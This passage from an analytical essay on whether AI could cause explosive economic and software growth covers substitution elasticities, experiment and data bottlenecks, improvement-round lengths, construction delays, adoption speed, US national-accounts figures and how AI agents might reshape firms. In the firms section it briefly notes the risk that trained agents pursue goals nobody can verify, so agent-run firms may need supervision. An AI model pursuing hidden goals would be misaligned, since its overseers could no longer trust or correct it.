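| 0.67 | 4-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold |

At 30 times the present pace, a decade of software progress would take four months. So for the next few years, it matters more whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 0.9 than whether it is above or below one. Whitfill and Wu's data can't distinguish 0.5 from 0.9.

The equal weights are also a guess. For a company with today's chips and a single researcher, the same formula implies that adding researchers, however many, could speed up work at most 32-fold. Thousands of researchers have probably produced a larger speedup, so either the weights or the elasticity must change as labor grows. They may change again when AI researchers outnumber people a thousand to one.

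### Working around scarce chips

Researchers short of chips can plan experiments more carefully, drop the less promising ones and test ideas on small models. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a number for how far researchers can scale down an experiment and still learn what would happen at full size. If a test at a thousandth of the size is good enough, the same chips support a thousand times as many tests. The model holds this number fixed, which assumes that AI is no better than people at extrapolating from small tests. If AI researchers became ten times better at it, they could run ten times as many useful experiments with the same chips.

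More efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. When training a model as good as last year's takes half the computing, the company can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. If experiments and AI labor both double whenever software efficiency doubles, neither becomes scarce relative to the other, and acceleration again requires only that λ exceed β. Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version excludes this possibility because it counts experiments as a fraction of the largest training run. A company that always trains the largest model its chips allow can't run more full-size experiments just because its software has improved.

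These replies are plausible, and AI that is good at designing experiments would strengthen them. But they depend on small experiments being a reliable guide to large models, and some of the most valuable discoveries in AI looked modest at small scale.

### Gains that appear only in large training runs

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated, from hundreds of published models, that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce these gains by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. They found a combined gain of less than tenfold. Even with generous estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, the total was below a hundredfold.

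Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. In a comparison with the LSTM, the standard design before it, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending such trends to the training budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a later correction to how companies balanced model size against the amount of training data together account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale. For a very small training run, the total gain is only about twentyfold.

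The earlier paper considered gains that grow with scale and judged them negligible, based on a statistical fit to past results. Gundlach and colleagues compared the designs directly, so their evidence on this point is better. But their largest transformer had about 29 million parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, and their figure of 3,360 depends on a long extrapolation. It also falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5.

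If they are right, some apparent progress in algorithms is really growth in computing. In one of their examples, a company trains ever larger models of the same design and invents nothing. Its measured efficiency still rises by about 63% a year if the baseline is an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all if the baseline is an ordinary transformer. If a 63% gain of this kind were part of the threefold yearly improvement that Cunningham and colleagues use, research would have produced only a 1.8-fold improvement, and r would drop from 1 to about 0.56.

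If a company's stock of chips stopped growing, it would keep its earlier gains, and a new design could still bring more at the size of its existing training runs. But Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large gains come from rare changes of design, with long periods of small refinements in between. More AI researchers might find the next such change sooner, but it is hard to estimate how much sooner from two past cases.

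### Data

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading because better data has improved AI far more in recent years than refinements to the models themselves. Millidge counts few new algorithms that had a massive effect. The main ones are reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and an extra training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and both depend on the right data.

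Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the study behind Patel's view of data, tested a similar claim on small models. It compared the effect of changing the model design from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, with the effect of changing the training data from a 2019 collection of web pages linked from Reddit to a much larger and more carefully filtered 2025 collection. Changing the data had the larger effect. This fits what Gundlach and colleagues found, since both designs are transformers and the refinements since 2017 brought only small gains at any scale.

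The size of the data effect is less clear. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of pretraining datasets in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though the new dataset introduced with the comparison achieved a tenfold gain. These figures cover only pretraining, and Millidge's argument is partly about later stages of training, where companies publish much less.

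If data is the main source of progress, a software explosion requires AI to improve data as quickly as it improves code. Improving records of practical work is harder than improving text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) looks for strong data bottlenecks and concludes that they would slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating. It responds to the objection that AI will need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to gather. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has had the same effect as adding data. If so, better algorithms would relieve a data shortage.

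AI research may be less affected by the shortage because AI companies already hold detailed records of their own code, experiments and results. They can produce more by running further experiments, though that again requires chips.

### Human judgment

AI might also write code and run experiments but remain poor at choosing what to investigate. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much this gap would matter. (He also wrote the 2019 paper on automation with Aghion and Charles Jones.) In the model, a laboratory splits a fixed budget between people and machines. The speed of research depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and how strongly the tasks left to people hold back the rest.

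Suppose machines now do half of all research tasks and account for a third of research spending, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. Making the machines infinitely good at their present tasks would speed up research only 2.25-fold. If AI could improve only half of what machines do, because the other half is the work of microscopes, buildings and the like, the speedup would be 1.44-fold. Much larger gains require AI to take over tasks that people do now.

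| Share of current human tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if machines are infinitely good | Improvement in machines needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25-fold | Impossible |
| 25% | 4-fold | Impossible |
| 50% | 9-fold | Impossible |
| 60% | 14-fold | Over 100-fold |
| 80% | 56-fold | About 11-fold |
| 90% | 225-fold | About 6-fold |
| 100% | No limit | About 4-fold |

Judgment would therefore prevent a tenfold speed-up only if it made up around half of what human researchers do. If it made up a tenth, research could still become up to 225 times faster. Once AI does most of the work, automating a few more tasks speeds up research far more than improving AI at the tasks it already does. With 60% of the human tasks automated, AI must become over a hundred times better at them to produce a tenfold speed-up. With 80% automated, it must become only about eleven times better.

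These limits are generous because they assume the laboratory can use what it saves on automated tasks to hire more people for the remaining ones. If it couldn't hire anyone, the 2.25-fold limit in the first row would be 1.5-fold. A company with a fixed stock of chips faces a similar constraint, because it can't use money saved on researchers to run more experiments. Benjamin Jones also expects the initial speed-up to be larger than the lasting one in fields where ideas get harder to find.

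The elasticity of one half comes partly from an earlier study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found about that value in the median field. The study measured how researchers of different ability combine in a team, and found that a brilliant scientist can't fully make up for a weak coauthor. That may reveal little about how AI workers combine with people, because an AI researcher can be copied, can read the results of every experiment in the company and can check a colleague's work with little effort. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research at the companies they studied, so their data have the same limitation.

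### Varying researchers and chips independently

Historical data can't easily separate these possibilities, because AI companies added researchers, chips and larger models all at once. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence. In one experiment, a company could give some teams ten times the labor, others ten times the computing, and others ten times both.

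If labor and computing have equal weight at the start, and doubling both doubles output, ten times the researchers on the same chips would raise a team's output by these factors:

- **Elasticity of zero:** no gain
- **Elasticity of 0.5:** 1.8-fold
- **Elasticity of one:** 3.2-fold
- **Elasticity of 2.58:** 4.6-fold

The teams with extra computing are needed too, because a small gain from extra researchers could also mean that labor has a low weight in research. Teams with ten times as much of both would show how much is lost to duplicated work.

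To choose between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, the company would also have to vary the size of the models that the teams are trying to improve. The pessimistic version is closer to the truth if teams working on larger models need proportionally more computing to make the same progress, and the optimistic version is closer if they can learn nearly as much from small models.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest making such a trial cheaper by replacing human labor with AI labor. This would also test whether elasticities measured on people apply to AI workers. A company could give teams ten or a hundred times as many AI agents, keep the number of chips for experiments fixed, and see how quickly the gains shrink. Repeating the trial with newer models would show whether better AI researchers get more out of each experiment, and so whether the chip shortage is easing or worsening.

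## How long improvement rounds, construction and adoption take

Most of the equations so far leave out delays. In them, a better algorithm immediately speeds up research, and a dollar of investment immediately becomes a working machine. In practice, a company has to train the next model, build the next factory and find customers who will change how they work. These steps take anywhere from weeks to decades, and they can keep the interval between human-level AI and explosive growth long even when every feedback loop is strong.

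### Generation time

Ord borrows the term "generation time" from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. For AI research, it means the time from one AI system to the better system it helps build. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round of improvement and ΔAₙ the gain in ability that the round brings. Ord proves that ability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

ΣTₙ is finite  and  ΣΔAₙ is infinite

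Infinitely many improvement rounds must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up without limit. If the rounds stay long, only a finite number can fit, however large their gains.

Ray Solomonoff's 1985 example meets both conditions. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the research behind the doublings. Once computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The total is

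2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The example assumes that each doubling needs no more research than the last and that chip factories can be built ever faster. Ord acknowledges that neither assumption is realistic.

Now suppose that every round takes six months, however able the AI becomes, and that each round squares its ability. Starting from 2, ability goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 within two years. The growth rate rises without limit, but only 20 rounds fit into a decade, so ability is finite at every date. Ability also stays finite if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, or if they shrink toward zero so slowly that their total length is infinite, as in the series 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on.

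Ord thinks improvement rounds probably have a minimum length. An AI agent can redesign its own tools in seconds, but a new pretraining method takes months and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades. The fast kinds of improvement affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so they soon run out if the slow kinds make no progress. Ord therefore expects progress to speed up as AI shortens the rounds, settle at a much faster but steady growth rate, and finally level off.

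The next table adds a minimum of three months, about the length of a large training run today, to Solomonoff's example.

| Total improvement | No minimum | Three-month minimum | Every round takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 3.9 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| About a thousandfold | 4 years | 5.3 years | 20 years |
| About a millionfold | 4 years | 7.8 years | 40 years |

The minimum generation time removes the singularity but delays the first 32-fold improvement by only about six weeks. After that, technology still improves 16-fold a year. Generation time therefore has little effect on when progress becomes fast, but a large effect on how far it goes soon afterward. The returns to research still determine whether progress speeds up at all.

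These delays cast the most doubt on very short forecasts. In the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, the singularity arrives in about a year when AI does every task. That is only enough time for four three-month training runs, and much of the acceleration comes from better chips, which need new equipment and often new factories. Their forecasts of nine or 16 years leave time for many more rounds of improvement.

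Accelerating growth alone doesn't show that a singularity is coming. Growth could be 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and keep rising that way forever without reaching a singularity. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

### Chip plants, power and robots

The economic feedback loop has a generation time too, and part of it is construction. If an economy would grow at the rate G when new capital starts working immediately, a delay of T years reduces growth to the g that solves

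g = G × e^(−gT)

This is Ord's growth equation with a delay, applied to capital. When growth is faster, a construction delay sacrifices more output, because the economy could have used the finished factory to build other things in the meantime. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds a similar effect with detailed industry data. Its results below assume full automation, factories running around the clock and no consumption.

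| Delay for buildings | Delay for equipment | Economy doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9 years |
| 6 months | 3 months | 1.1 years |
| 1 year | 3 months | 1.2 years |
| 2 years | 6 months | 1.5 years |

These delays are about half the construction time because builders commit materials gradually. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The essay's doubling time of about a year is consistent with *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought.

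Consumption makes the delays more serious. Under the formula, an economy that reinvested everything would still grow 30% a year with an average delay of about four years. If people consumed half of what could be reinvested, growth would fall below 30% once the average delay exceeded about 19 months, which corresponds to roughly three years of construction.

Some of what AI needs takes at least that long. The chip manufacturer TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. The first of the two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia took about ten years to build. Data centers can be built much faster. xAI assembled its first large one in Memphis in 122 days, inside an existing factory building. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* had thought advanced chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling the economy's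 physical capital every year, but considers it unlikely to prevent fairly fast growth.

Robots are a smaller problem. In the essay's second part, more than 20 million of them are at work about four years after full automation. The essay cites an Epoch AI estimate that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses energy as the best single measure of the economy's size during the transition, and energy output would take longer to double than output of machinery and metals. Machinery and metals output could double within months, because today's economy makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would require. Energy is already a large industry with little to spare, and power plants need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output.

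| Conditions after full automation | Energy output doubles | Energy output quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Current factory hours, no delays, consumption fixed | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Around the clock, no delays, consumption fixed | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Around the clock, half-year delay, up to 50% saved | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Around the clock, one-year delay, up to 30% saved | 6.7 years | Over 10 years |

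In the third row, energy output grows by an average of 17% a year during the first doubling and 35% during the second. If total output grew as fast as energy output, its growth would pass 30% a year around the fifth year. In the last row, the second doubling takes more than three years, so growth averages less than about 23% a year and the interval could exceed a decade. On these figures, the economic interval depends on how long building takes, even if AI software improves every few months, because better software shortens the interval only if it helps people build faster or need to build less.

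Scrapping existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, since people still use most of them. Switching fuels could add more time. The essay estimates that a fourfold expansion of the economy would largely exhaust recoverable oil. At its fastest, an economy running on solar power and batteries would double in about 1.5 years and one running on nuclear power in 1.4, compared with 0.9 for today's mix of fuels.

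All these times assume that investors redirect money toward growth immediately and that automated construction works well from the start. Damon Binder, who wrote the essay, acknowledges that an initial learning period would add time, but the economy may also have begun to shift toward heavy industry before full automation, which would save some. A post introducing Forethought's interview with Binder objects that his analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood."

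Public opposition is one reason people might build more slowly than they could. On November 3, 2026, US voters faced 41 local ballot measures on data centers in ten states, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that they sided against the industry almost every time. The news site Capital B says that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution.

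A company that loses a vote in one town can build in another, so these results alone are a modest obstacle. But complaints would grow with construction, and even short delays add up. In the essay's model with 50% saving, lengthening the average delay from six months to a year moves the first doubling of energy output from 4.3 to 5.8 years. Binder replies that competition makes restraint hard to sustain. Suppose two equal economies could each grow at a continuously compounded rate of 80% a year by reinvesting everything. If one did so and the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice as large as the second after two years. That would put pressure on national governments, though it may not persuade people who live next to a proposed site.

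### How quickly firms put AI to use

Electricity took about four decades to transform American factories. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, according to Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). They took roughly two more decades to reach half. Many early adopters replaced a steam engine with one large motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the floor to suit the work.

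Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s.

How fast adoption must be to produce explosive growth depends on how much AI would eventually raise output. Suppose that using human-level AI throughout the economy would eventually raise output tenfold. The table shows the average growth this would bring for different adoption times.

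| Time to full adoption | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|
| 40 years | 6% |
| 20 years | 12% |
| 10 years | 26% |
| 5 years | 58% |

Firms would have to finish adopting AI in just under nine years for growth to average 30%. If electric motors had kept spreading along a symmetrical S-shaped curve, their use would have taken about 40 years to rise from 5% to 95%. AI would therefore have to spread more than four times as fast.

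Human-level AI might well be adopted faster than earlier technologies, because much of the delay with those was human work. Engineers had to redesign factories, programmers had to write software for each business, and employees had to learn new routines. Human-level AI could do most of that work itself, and it would reach firms through computers they already own. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, contrasts steam and electricity, which multiplied what workers could do, with AI, which might replace workers' intelligence. Cutting a plane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none removes the limit on output per pilot. Innovation has always created new tasks for people while machines took over old ones, but Nordhaus argues that superintelligent machines could automate tasks faster than new ones appear.

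Adoption can be delayed even when installation takes little work. Firms have contracts to honor and recent equipment to pay off, insurers want a record of safe operation, and a hospital board may wait for another hospital to try a system first. AI could prepare the paperwork in minutes without speeding up the decision to adopt.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026), the best survey of firms so far, covered more than 5,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

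These answers are good evidence that adoption can be widespread but shallow. They are much weaker evidence about human-level AI, because the executives were describing tools that assist employees. Most had no experience of AI that could replace employees, so they had little basis for estimating how quickly a competitor could run a whole department with it. Their forecasts also predate most of the progress of 2026.

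### What national accounts would show first

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, proposed a way to look for an approaching acceleration in official statistics. The underlying model has two inputs, labor and "information capital," such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above one and information capital keeps improving quickly, information capital accounts for a growing share of production and growth rises without limit. In one simulation, where information capital improves 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25, growth stays unremarkable for about 70 years and then rises sharply.

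Nordhaus sets the threshold at growth of 20% a year, which the simulation reaches when capital receives about 80% of income. Several other quantities should start to change before then, and Nordhaus checked six predictions against US data up to about 2015. The data weakly supported two of them, and extrapolating either trend put the threshold roughly a century away.

Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from an initial estimate of 3.4%. Investment in AI and software was one reason for the revision. But quarterly growth is volatile. The annual rate was 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) gives 2.5% and 2.2% for the next two quarters. Over those four quarters, the economy grew about 2.3%.

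Much of the recent strength comes from building AI, which counts as output whether or not anyone later uses it well. Niu (2026) reports in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, on the Chinese financial site CFi, that business investment in equipment rose at an annual rate of 21.8%, and investment in software, research and other intellectual property at 13.6%. At the same time, trade subtracted 3.2 percentage points from growth, partly because many of the chips and servers come from abroad. Domestic construction and programming add to US output immediately, but imported equipment does not. When a US company imports $10 billion of servers, the accounts add $10 billion for investment and subtract $10 billion for imports, so the purchase adds nothing to output until the company puts the servers to productive use.

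According to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because the government had new data on software prices. If software is cheaper than statisticians thought, the same spending buys more software, which means more output. A third estimate is due on December 23 (EconoTimes, *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%*, 2026).

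Gains from using AI should appear as more output per hour of work, especially in industries that buy AI instead of making it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, with no increase in hours worked. Growth over the year was 2.4%, revised up from 2.1%. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by an average of 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

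The table sets Nordhaus's results beside the newer figures.

| What should happen as an acceleration approaches | Nordhaus's result | Latest US evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labor easily (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous | No official figure measures it |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Up on the last cycle, close to the average since 1947 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, threshold around 2100 | Labor's share at a record low of 52.7% |
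| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Investment is rising quickly, but the total stock responds slowly |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Positive, over 100 years away | Heavy spending on servers and software points the same way |
| Productivity rises quickly outside information technology | Negative | Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1% over the year |

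Labor's falling share of output is the clearest change in the direction Nordhaus predicted. Everything other than labor now receives 47.3% of nonfarm business output. At Nordhaus's trend of 0.47 percentage points a year, that figure would reach 80% in about 70 years, close to the original date of 2100. Reaching 80% by 2040 would require a rise about five times as fast. Nordhaus cautions that nobody fully understands why capital's share has risen, so AI may have little to do with the latest record.

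The version that Nordhaus published in 2021 has a somewhat different list of tests. One of them, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that wage growth should accelerate. Capital takes most of the gains in the model, but output grows so quickly that workers' pay soars anyway. In the United States, hourly pay adjusted for inflation rose only 0.7% over the past year.

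Early signs of explosive growth could also appear in manufacturing, because machinery and metals expand first in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, long before energy does. US manufacturing output has grown only 0.1% a year since the end of 2019, and the current boom relies heavily on hardware made in Asia. An industrial expansion might therefore show up first in the national accounts of Taiwan, South Korea or China.

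One participant in the forum discussion objects that Nordhaus's tests use fairly little data from a short period and depend on strong assumptions about what technological change would look like. Nordhaus's model also has a constant elasticity of substitution, which is a more serious limitation. Human-level AI would make machines much better substitutes for people within a few years, so a trend from before that change is weak evidence of what follows it.

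Explosive growth could then come with little warning. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that machine workers start at 1% of the human workforce and multiply 3.3-fold a year while the rest of the economy grows 3%. Total output would grow about 5% in the first year, 10% in the second, 24% in the third and 59% in the fourth. The first year would be hard to tell from an ordinary boom, especially while statisticians were still revising the figures.

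## Whether today's firms last through a fast transition

Established firms took decades to rebuild themselves around electricity and computers. New firms built around AI from the start could skip that work and take the established firms' customers. Growth models mostly leave out both the rebuilding and the replacement.

### How growth models treat firms

Most growth models contain one "representative firm" that stands for every business in the economy. In the model by Jones and Tonetti, this firm takes wages, the cost of capital and the price of its product as given, and divides the available workers and machines among tasks. Firms in the model never reorganize, go bankrupt or lose their market to a newcomer. The model also fixes investment at 20% of output and research at another constant share, so changes in profits don't affect how much anyone invests. Davidson and colleagues similarly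 assume that a constant fraction of output pays for chips.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, proves that this simplification is harmless if doubling a firm's workers and machines exactly doubles its output. Firms could then merge or split while every worker and machine stayed on the same task, so the number of firms would make no difference to output. The number does matter if large firms are more or less productive than small ones, or if reorganizing is expensive.

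Leaving out firms probably biases the two models in opposite directions. Davidson and colleagues automate tasks in a single step, which leaves firms no time to reorganize, so their intervals are too short in this respect. Jones and Tonetti take the pace of automation from data for 1950 to 2023. That pace already includes the delays of real firms, which the model treats as slower improvement in machines. Their projection is therefore too slow if AI allows new firms to replace old ones faster than in the past.

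The faster new firms grow, the more they could speed up the transition by replacing established ones. Suppose the established firms in an industry need ten years to reorganize around AI. A competitor that starts with 1% of the market and triples its sales every year could serve the whole market in just over four years. If its sales grow by only 50% a year, it needs more than 11 years, and the established firms have time to adapt.

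### What established firms have that AI needs

An established firm has working plants, licenses, customers who trust it, records of how past jobs turned out, and employees who know things nobody has written down. Economists call all of these except the plants intangible capital. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) ask what would happen to firms if anyone could use AI that surpasses people in most intellectual work. They point out that new kinds of intangible capital have usually taken many years to build, which favors firms that already have what AI needs.

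Know-how can be especially slow to acquire. In 1985 engineers at Matsushita Electric were trying to build a home bread machine, but the dough kept baking unevenly, and X-rays of good and bad loaves didn't explain why. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, spent months as an apprentice to a hotel's head baker and learned how the baker stretched and twisted the dough. The team then needed another year to build the motion into the machine. AI might have shortened that year, but it would still have needed access to the baker.

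Chatterji and colleagues suggest thinking of a firm as a network of processes, each of which feeds the next. Making one process faster achieves little if a later one can't keep up. An insurer whose AI settles claims in minutes, for example, may still pay them once a week. Larger gains require redesigning how work moves through the network, and the people who do this have to stop some of their ordinary work. If a tenth of all workers spent a year on such redesign, and labor's share of income were 0.6, output would be about 6% lower that year, so explosive growth could begin with a decline.

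The same costs give new firms an opportunity, since they have no old network to take apart. But Chatterji and colleagues note that large firms may have better access to computing and closer relationships with AI developers. A firm that can reorganize more cheaply than its rivals also earns extra profit until they catch up. AI agents might build intangible capital much faster than people, and once a model has learned a skill, anyone with its weights can copy it, so an apprenticeship like Tanaka's would have to happen only once.

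Established firms therefore seem safest where AI needs a license or a plant, as in hospitals and power generation, and least safe where the whole product is information. If a firm fails, its successor may still be able to buy a usable plant, so the time between human-level AI and explosive growth depends more on whether plants survive than on whether their owners do.

### Coase and the limits of firms

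Much larger firms might also replace existing ones. In 1933 the economist Frank Knight wrote that the prospect of monopoly profit gives firms a "powerful incentive to continuous and unlimited expansion." In 1937 Ronald Coase gave the standard account of what stops them. Buying from outsiders takes work, because someone has to find a supplier, agree on a price and write a contract. Directing employees avoids that work, but managers have limited attention and make more mistakes as the organization grows. A firm expands until doing one more job itself costs as much as paying an outsider.

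*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) argues that many of the limits on firms come from human nature. People can pass on only part of what they know, and most would rather work less. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers could design them not to shirk. When one agent gets better at a job, its firm can copy the improvement to all the others. More production also generates more training data, so costs could keep falling as the firm grows.

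Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialized firms into one with a few large firms, each active in many industries. But they warn that nobody can be sure what goals a trained agent is pursuing, so a firm with a million agents might still need a good deal of supervision.

### How human teams hold out against better AI

Imas and colleagues build a model around two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at the work itself, and coordination is skill at working with others. In their main example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

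L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

- **L** is the team's competence, which is low if the team is weak at any necessary skill.
- **The middle factor** is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows.
- **c** is the team's average coordination. If it is below one, the last factor shrinks as the firm grows, because each worker has more colleagues to keep up with.

Output per worker is highest when the firm has 1.75/(1−c) − 1 workers, where c is coordination. If c is 0.75, the best size is six workers. More competence raises output at every size but doesn't change the best size.

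The example has six coders, who each score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers with the opposite scores. L is the harmonic mean of a team's average coding score and its average writing score, so a low average in either skill pulls it down sharply. L is 1.8 for a team of coders and 5 for a team with equal numbers of coders and writers. With coordination at 0.75, mixed firms of six produce 13.8 per person.

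Suppose an AI scores 3 on both tasks. Its L is then 3, well above that of any of the twelve people working alone. But every copy has the same weaknesses, so a firm of six copies that coordinate as well as people do produces only 8.3 per copy. The human team produces more per dollar unless a copy costs less than 60% of what a person does, and people can stay competitive longer by accepting lower pay.

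AI that could do every task as well as the specialists would score 9 on both and easily beat the human team. Combining specialists therefore protects human firms before human-level AI arrives, but not for long afterward. It also helps explain why AI can outperform most people on tests without yet changing the economy much.

Tests of individuals also don't measure the value of coordination. The example includes two coordinators who score 1 on both tasks, so they would come last on any individual test. But their coordination score is 0.97, and adding them to the other twelve raises total output from 165 to 182.

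AI displaces people gradually if both work in the same firms, because each improvement in AI's skills lets the firms replace a few more people. If they work in separate firms, people keep their jobs until AI firms become cheaper, and then the human firms all close. In one version of the example, AI scores 4 on both tasks and gradually gets better at coordinating. When its coordination reaches about 0.85, an AI firm produces as much per copy as a human firm does per person, and employment among the specialists drops from twelve to zero.

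### The threshold for one giant firm

Once AI's coordination score passes one, a level no person in the example reaches, a larger AI firm always produces more per copy than a smaller one. Imas and colleagues prove that in a large enough market, one giant firm then produces nearly all output.

The table applies their formula to AI whose coordination improves in equal steps. It holds competence at 1 and assumes that no firm can have more than a million copies.

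| Coordination score | Best firm size | Output per copy | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 copies | 2.5 | – |
| 0.8 | 8 copies | 3.1 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 16 or 17 copies | 3.9 | 28% |
| 1.0 | A million copies | 5.8 | 47% |
| 1.1 | A million copies | 23 | About 300% |
| 1.2 | A million copies | 91 | About 300% |

If the score rose by 0.1 each year, output per copy would grow by 20% to 50% a year for three years and then quadruple every year. Growth would speed up because better coordination makes large firms worthwhile, and large firms also gain more from it. An extra 0.1 raises output per worker by about 21% in a firm of six but fourfold in a firm of a million. Economic takeoff could therefore be abrupt even if AI's abilities rose steadily, and tests of single AI systems would give no warning.

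But firm size can change suddenly without a sudden change in output. At a score of 0.99 the best firm has 174 copies, and at 1.01 it has as many as the cap allows, yet output per copy is only about 22% higher. Large gains require a score well above one, enough customers for everything a giant firm makes, and the buildings and equipment that the formula leaves out. Imas and colleagues call the formula "a little 'ad hoc'" and expect regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent a "firm singularity" in practice.

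Today's AI seems to be far below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Ord that the output of a group of AI agents rises with the number of agents to the power of 0.48 to 0.68. Doubling the number of agents raises output by 39% to 60%, whereas an exponent above one would more than double it. In their formula, exponents this low make the best AI firm a team of two to five copies. These estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is often the reason for using many agents. Imas and colleagues also cite tests in which groups of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because they lost information, took conflicting actions and checked their work poorly.

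So far, startups built around AI employ about 25% fewer people than similar startups and have fewer layers of management, as the model predicts for the period when AI is getting more competent but still coordinates badly. This is weak evidence for the later jump, since firms would also be small if AI never reached the threshold.

### AI inside a company and AI that runs one

A company that uses AI as an assistant still works at the pace of its managers, meetings and approvals. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) contrasts this use with "AI-native production," in which AI does whole jobs. In a company run by AI, AI would also decide what to produce and how to organize the work.

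The difference affects who has money to invest. In Wossnig's main simulations, the owners of AI models collect about an eighth of total output as profit above their competitive costs. If AI does whole jobs, and this profit grows as automation spreads, it reaches about a quarter of output, or nearly half in the extreme case. The cheap machine workers from the earlier calculation yield twice their cost each year and wear out at 10% a year. With those workers, if the owners reinvested all their profit and nobody else invested, growth would be 15% a year when profit is an eighth of output and 40% when it is a quarter.

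High profits could also slow growth, since they make AI more expensive for every other firm. Wossnig chose the starting share as an illustration, and competition between AI companies could reduce it. The simulations can't show which effect on growth is stronger, because their production function limits how far output can rise.

The law may slow companies run by AI more than companies that only use it. A business must be able to sign contracts, sue and be sued, but AI agents have no legal identity. Hadfield and Koh describe two solutions. A registered person or company could answer for everything an agent does, though courts rarely hold anyone liable for actions they couldn't have foreseen. Alternatively, governments could make agents legal persons with assets that a court could seize. People don't have to wait for either solution, because they can already set up an ordinary corporation and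 let AI make most of its decisions, but they would be taking on a legal risk that is hard to insure.

### The feedback loop inside one AI company

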